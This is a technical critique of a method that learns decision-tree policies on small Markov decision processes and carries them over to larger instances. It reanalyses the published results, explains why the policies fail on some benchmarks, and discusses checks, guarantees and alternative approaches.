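Azeem and colleagues conclude that their method produces good policies "beyond reach of any other methods". Only six of the 13 combinations in their tables can support this claim. Seven include an instance that Storm could not solve, but in one of those, csma with 13 stations, they could not evaluate the tree either.

The uniform policy and the tree both have a value of 1 in three of the six instances: 34 dining philosophers, pnueli-zuck with 34 processes, and csma with K = 13. On the philosophers, Smart LSS does worse than the uniform policy, probably because its policies always make the same choice in a given state and can get trapped, as in the running example.

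Two more of the six are zeroconf_dl with a deadline of 3200, one minimising and the other maximising. In the minimising case, the tree's value is about 10^−134, which is too small to distinguish from 0 by simulation. In the maximising case, it is 0.01, against 0.00 for Smart LSS. The simulation has an error of 0.01, so this difference could be due to chance.

The remaining one is mer with n = 55000, where the tree's value is 0.20. Smart LSS and the uniform policy have no value for comparison, because their runs exceeded the maximum length. The average of the 1,000 random policies is close to 0, but the best of them also reaches 0.20. Judging by the published variance, about two of the 1,000 were that good, while none was at n = 21000. The tree reaches this value without depending on luck, but random sampling can sometimes find good policies for mer too.

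The method clearly beats all its competitors only on instances that Storm can solve. These results are still good evidence that the tree generalizes, since it was not learned from those instances, but they are weaker evidence that the method succeeds where everything else fails.

For the philosophers and pnueli-zuck at N = 34, the tree's value of 1 proves that the tree is optimal, because no probability can exceed 1. In this respect the results are stronger than Azeem and colleagues suggest when they write that near-optimality can be proved only as far as exact solvers reach. There is no such proof for the maximising case of zeroconf_dl or for mer. Their values stay at 0.01 and 0.20 as the instances grow and match the optimum on the smaller ones, so it is reasonable to expect that they also match it on the largest.

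### The time to build and the time to measure

Building a tree usually took less than five seconds, but the one for zeroconf_dl took three to three and a half minutes because its base instance is larger. Each tree has to be built only once.

Measuring the tree takes extra time on every new instance, and the amount varies a lot between models. For mer, it was 0.375 seconds at both n = 1000 and n = 55000. For pnueli-zuck, it rose from 0.8 seconds with 5 processes to 20 seconds with 34. The worst case is the some_before property of csma, where exact evaluation took 4 seconds with three stations and 957 seconds with five. With eight stations, Azeem and colleagues had to simulate, which took 20,392 seconds (more than five and a half hours), and with 13 they ran out of resources.

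Measuring a policy can take longer than finding the best one. Storm computed the optimum for eight stations in less than an hour. For the all-stations property of csma with N = 2 and K = 8, it found the optimum in less than a minute, while the exact evaluation of the tree took 911 seconds. This may be because some of Storm's engines store the MDP in a compressed form that the evaluation of the tree could not use.

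The simulation is probably slow more because of the program than because of the model. Azeem and colleagues wrote their own simulator for the trees. MODES completed the whole Smart LSS search, which simulates many policies, in 167 seconds with eight stations and 620 seconds with 13. A faster simulator might be able to measure the tree with 13 stations too.

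## When the policy does not carry over, and how to recognise it

The tree does worse, often much worse, in eight of the 21 combinations that Azeem and colleagues tested than in the other 13. Four of the eight come from consensus, which has two properties and two parameters to increase. The property "disagree" is the probability that the processes finish with different values, and "c2" is the probability that they all finish with one particular value.

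| Model and aim | Instance | Optimum (Storm) | Tree | Smart LSS | Uniform | Random (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| csma, all stations, maximise | N = 3 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| csma, all stations, maximise | N = 5 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| csma, all stations, maximise | N = 6 | unsolved | 0.01 (simulated) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Pac-Man, minimise | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
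| Pac-Man, minimise | 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mer, maximise | x = 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.20 | no result | no result | 0.00 |
| mer, maximise | x = 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 | no result | no result | 0.00 |
| consensus, disagree, maximise | N = 2, K = 2 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| consensus, disagree, maximise | N = 7, K = 2 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| consensus, c2, minimise | N = 2, K = 2 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
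| consensus, c2, minimise | N = 7, K = 2 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| zeroconf_dl, minimise | N = 32000 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Azeem and colleagues discuss the causes for csma, Pac-Man and mer, but not for consensus and zeroconf_dl.

### More stations

On the all-stations property of csma with five stations, the tree scores 0.05, while the best possible value is 0.70. Even the worst of the 1,000 random policies scored 0.14. Azeem and colleagues point out that a policy must consider every station to get all the messages through, but a tree learned from models with two and three stations tests only the variables of those stations.

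This cannot explain the result for three stations. That instance was one of the two base instances, so the learner had all the variables it needed, and a tree that reproduced the optimal decisions would have reached 0.86. The learned policy reached only 0.52, about the same as the worst random policy (0.51). The most likely cause is the merging of the two data sets, with its missing variables and tied votes. The collapse at five stations may therefore have two causes, only one of which is related to size.

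With base instances of the same sizes, the tree for the some_before property matches the optimum at both three and five stations. Azeem and colleagues attribute this to the property concerning only some station, so that acting well on the first three is enough. This explanation is doubtful, because the aim is to *minimise* the probability that some station delivers early, which means delaying every station. Perhaps collisions among the first three stations also block the shared channel for the rest.

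The rule of thumb needs to take the aim into account. A few modules can be enough if the aim is to make something happen to at least one module, or to leave at least one module unaffected. The faulty mutual-exclusion protocol is an example, since two participants are enough for a violation.

### A longer game

The lowest possible crash probability in Pac-Man stays at 0.55 as the game lengthens from 5 steps to 200. But the tree learned from a 5-step game crashes with probability 0.87 in a 25-step game and almost always in a 200-step game. Azeem and colleagues explain that a policy for staying safe for a given number of steps contains no information about how to stay safe for longer.

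The base instance may have contained no useful information. At 5 steps, the random policies scored 0.55 on average and ranged from 0.51 to 0.61. With 1,000 runs per policy, chance would produce about that much spread. Every policy probably has the same value at 5 steps, in which case the tree learned arbitrary choices.

Longer base games help a little. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) reimplemented 1–2–3–Go! and learned a tree from games of 14 to 18 steps. Of the games they checked, the tree kept the crash probability at or below 0.56 in all those of up to 20 steps and in none of the longer ones.

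Azeem and colleagues name Pac-Man at 25 steps and csma with three stations as the two instances where random policies beat the tree. In Pac-Man, where lower is better, the random policies averaged 0.92 and the tree scored 0.87, so only the best random policies, with scores down to 0.69, beat the tree. In csma, the random average also beats the tree with five and six stations.

### Changed probabilities

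In mer, an arbiter shares a rover's resources between two users and must never grant communication and driving at once. The policy schedules the moves to make this violation as likely as possible. As x, the probability that a user keeps a resource, rises from 0.01 to 0.89, the highest achievable probability of a violation rises from 0.20 to 0.67, but the tree's stays at 0.20. Azeem and colleagues conclude that the best policy changes with x, and that a tree cannot adapt to this because it tests state variables and not probabilities.

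Arya and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. Their trees, which also test only state variables, reached at least 95% of the optimum on every held-out instance, whether x or the number of requests varied. Arya and colleagues note that the optimal actions hardly change between instances. If so, a single tree can work for all these values of x, and the original one failed because of its base instance, which had one request and x = 0.01. A decision that matters a lot at x = 0.89 may make almost no difference at x = 0.01. A base instance with a larger x would be easy to try.

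### Consensus and zeroconf_dl

In the standard PRISM model of consensus, N processes toss coins to move a shared counter up or down until it reaches one of two limits. The counter starts at (K + 1) · N, and the limits are N and (2K + 1) · N. One of the base instances has two processes and K = 8, so the counter starts at 18 and the limits are 2 and 34. With two processes and K = 2, it starts at 6 and the limits are 2 and 10.

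A test like "counter > 30" therefore identifies states close to the upper limit in the base instance, but it is never true at K = 2 and is true almost everywhere at K = 55. This alone could ruin the policy. The reported instances with more processes all have K = 2, so they differ from the base instances in both parameters, and the results do not show which change does more harm.

At K = 55 and above, the gap nearly disappears, but only because there is little left to gain. The best policy and the tree both cause disagreement with a probability that rounds to 0.00.

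In zeroconf_dl, N is the number of devices already on the network. It affects only the chance that a randomly picked address is taken, which is N/65,024. For maximisation, the tree matches the optimum at every N, and the optimum equals this chance to two decimals. But for minimisation, the tree's value at N = 32,000 is twice the optimum.

The larger N may only have made an existing fault visible. At N = 1000 and a deadline of 200, the same tree was already far off in relative terms, but both probabilities were too small for the difference to matter. The other parameters also differ between the base instance, which has K = 2 and a deadline of 50, and the tests with larger N, which have K = 1 and a deadline of 10.

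### Why success on every tested size is not a proof

A small change to the running example shows how a tree can be optimal for one size and useless for the next. The change swaps the two actions at x = 1 from block 10 on, so that a leaves the block and b goes back to (m, 0).

For k = 1 to k = 9, the model has no block 10, and the tree "b if x > 0, otherwise a" is optimal. Learning from all nine instances, or learning from one and testing on the other eight, would reveal no fault. At k = 10, the process reaches the last block with probability 0.5^9, or 1/512. There the tree takes a at (10, 0) and b at (10, 1), so the process alternates between the two states forever. The tree's value is 0, while the optimum is 1/512.

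The same construction works with any number in place of 10, so no finite set of successful tests can rule out a failure on a larger instance without more knowledge of the model. Here the fault would be visible in the model description, because a guard would have to contain the number 10. It is worth searching the guards for constants beyond the range of the tested instances.

Failures this abrupt also occur when nobody has set out to construct them. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two large language models write the weights of six small neural networks for a taxi that has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. All six succeeded with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks, unchanged, on three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1, but two succeeded with probability 0.

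The two models are identical until the taxi finishes the second job. The failing networks go wrong in the states after that. Those are goal states in the two-job model, so they had no influence on the first result. A tree from 1–2–3–Go! would also lack data on those states, because Algorithm 1 leaves out goal states.

### A checking routine

Before learning a policy, one can check what the parameter changes: the number of modules, the range of a variable, the length of the run, or only probabilities. If it adds modules, one can then check whether a policy can reach the goal through a few of them. If it widens a range, one can see from the guards whether limits move with the parameter, as they do in consensus.

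Next, discard every base or test instance whose minimum and maximum coincide. This would probably have excluded the 5-step game of Pac-Man.

One check after learning is to evaluate the tree on its own base instances. If there is only one and the tree is exact, its value must equal the optimum. With several base instances, a value below the optimum means that merging their data made the policy worse. For csma with three stations, this check took 4.6 seconds and would have revealed the problem before the tree was applied to larger instances.

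The next step is to measure the tree on held-out, mid-sized instances that Storm can still solve. All eight weaker cases show a gap on instances that Storm solved. The trend in the gap matters as well as its size. For disagreement in consensus, the optimum rises from 0.34 to 0.38 between five and seven processes, while the tree's value falls from 0.10 to 0.07.

An absolute gap can be misleading when all values are small. In the modified running example, it is only 0.002 at k = 10. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, use a better measure, which divides the gap by the range of possible values:

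|V − V^σ| / (V_max − V_min).

The result is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the worst possible one. The modified example at k = 10 and Pac-Man at 200 steps both score 1, to the precision of the published values.

Policies should be compared by their values rather than decision by decision. One of Gross's networks chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states and still met its safety requirement with probability 0. Two others chose one in only 39% of the states but reached the optimal probability, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect it.

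On the large instance, the optimum is unknown, but the tree can still be compared with the uniform policy and Smart LSS. With six csma stations, Smart LSS finds a policy with a value of 0.21, which is enough to reject a tree with a value of 0.01. A tie with these baselines is much weaker evidence. In Pac-Man at 300 steps, for example, the tree and all the random methods crash practically every time, although the trend on smaller instances suggests that 0.55 is possible.

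### Better inputs for the tree

One remedy is to give the learner the parameters as inputs too, so that the tree can contain a test like "x > 0.5". Azeem and colleagues did not try this. The base instances would need different values of the parameter, because the tree cannot split on an input that never changes. Even then, the tree would treat all values above the largest one in the base instances alike.

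For Pac-Man, the useful input would be the number of steps left, because the best decision with ten steps to go is the same however long the game has already lasted. A tree learned from games of up to 18 steps could therefore play the last 18 steps of a longer game well, but it would have no data for the first 182 steps of a 200-step game.

Arya and colleagues ran the kind of wider test that Azeem had called for, using grid worlds where an agent has to visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle. With the original method, trees learned on the raw variables met all the requirements on an average of 1.2% of the random test grids. The trees had learned the goals' coordinates in the training grids, and the goals were elsewhere in the new ones. Arya and colleagues also tested a related idea, which was to give the learner features computed from the map, such as whether a move brings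 the agent closer to the next goal. With these features, the average was 58%.

On the other two models, similar features made the trees worse. In Pac-Man, the tree passed at two of six game lengths instead of four. In mer, it passed one of three test instances instead of all three when x varied, and none when the number of requests varied. This may be because extra features give a greedy learner more ways to separate a small data set by coincidence.

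A policy for models with more modules needs features that do not refer to a numbered module. In csma, one such feature could be the number of stations that still have a message to send. The leaves would have to change too, since a label like "station 2 sends" cannot select station 5. Arya and colleagues use rules that allow any action with certain properties, such as any move that brings the agent closer and is not risky. A similar rule for csma could apply to any number of stations.

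Generalised planning, a field that looks for one policy for a whole collection of planning problems, has long used features of this kind. According to a theorem in *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025), a policy solves a finite or infinite collection if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic on every problem in the collection, meaning that it always offers a next step until it reaches the goal, never enters a dead end and never returns to an earlier state.

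The criterion does not carry over directly to MDPs. In the running example, even the best policy risks reaching the sink at every coin toss, so it is not safe in this sense. Better features alone do not guarantee a good policy, and the resulting tree's performance still needs to be measured on each instance.

### Guarantees for instances nobody has examined

The strongest guarantee would be a cutoff theorem, which states that if a property holds for all instances up to a certain size, it holds for all larger ones. Emerson and Namjoshi proved such results in 1995 for rings of identical processes that pass a token, where five processes are enough for certain kinds of property, but only for systems without probabilities. A tree would need a cutoff for its value or its distance from the optimum. This cutoff has to depend on the model, because changing the 10 to 1,000 in the running example raises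 any valid cutoff to at least 1,000.

A proof for infinitely many instances is more realistic when a parameter changes only probabilities. Once the tree has fixed the choices in mer, the model becomes a Markov chain with an unspecified parameter x. Parameter lifting can check a bound on the value for an interval of x at once, and *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) extends it to more kinds of chains and parameter regions. This would guarantee the bound for every x in the interval, but not for other numbers of requests.

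Statistical guarantees are weaker but easier to obtain. Suppose that future instances come from a known probability distribution over the parameters. One can then draw n instances from it, independently of those used for learning, and measure the tree on each. If the tree meets the requirement on all of them, then with confidence 1 − δ it fails on at most a share

1 − δ^(1/n)

of the distribution. With 59 instances and 95% confidence, this share is just under 5%. But this is a statement about typical draws. If the distribution covers k = 1 to k = 9, it implies nothing about k = 10.

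Arya and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker that bounds the risk of a policy on unseen MDPs drawn from a distribution. Those MDPs share one state space, so the approach suits varying x in mer better than varying the number of stations in csma.

### Alternatives to carrying over a tree

*Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) presents SHARP, a tool that solves the large MDP itself in pieces. SHARP divides the states into blocks and solves each block while keeping the values of neighbouring states fixed. It solves a block again when those values change noticeably, and splits blocks whose states have very different values.

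For maximal probabilities, the resulting policy is within 2(ε + η)/α of the optimum. Here ε is the tolerance of the local solver, η is the largest remaining mismatch at the borders between blocks, and α is the smallest probability, over all actions, of immediately ending the run in the goal or a sink. The bound requires α to be positive, so it does not apply to the running example, where α is 0 because action a never ends the run.

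SHARP took 153 seconds on a model with 16 consecutive stages and 788,000 states, while PRISM took 296. SHARP was slower than PRISM on zeroconf and firewire, and about seven times slower on consensus, because the blocks of such protocols depend too much on one another. It also needs more memory than PRISM, so it does not help with models that are too large to store.

Schmidt and colleagues, who include Weininger from the 1–2–3–Go! team, carry over conditions on the state variables rather than decisions. They look for minimal conditions that are sufficient for an outcome, such as a high probability of reaching the goal, and merge the states that satisfy the same conditions. In one version, a second player then chooses which of the merged states the process is really in. Solving this game once with a hostile second player and once with a helpful one gives an interval guaranteed to contain the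 optimal value.

When conditions from models with about 10,000 states were applied to models with about a million, the policy stayed close to optimal on several models but became the worst possible on others. The interval bounds the optimum from both sides, so it provides a warning that a tree cannot. However, the method still has to go through the large model's states to merge them.

Arya and colleagues replace the tree learner with a large language model that writes a list of rules. PRISM checks the rules on small instances, and the language model receives the states where they fail, for up to seven rounds. The best of the three language models produced rules that met all the requirements on 91% of the random test grids. All three matched the trees on mer, but none of their rules passed the Pac-Man games of 50 and 100 steps.

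Their system uses PRISM to check the stored rules on each new instance before applying them, rather than relying on these averages. The check takes a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds for writing new rules. If no stored list of rules passes and the language model cannot produce one that does, the system postpones the run or computes a policy for that instance alone. The same check would work for a tree from 1–2–3–Go!, as long as the induced Markov chain is small enough. For Pac-Man with 100 steps, PRISM could not build the full model, but it could check the part that the rules allow, which has 14.1 million states.
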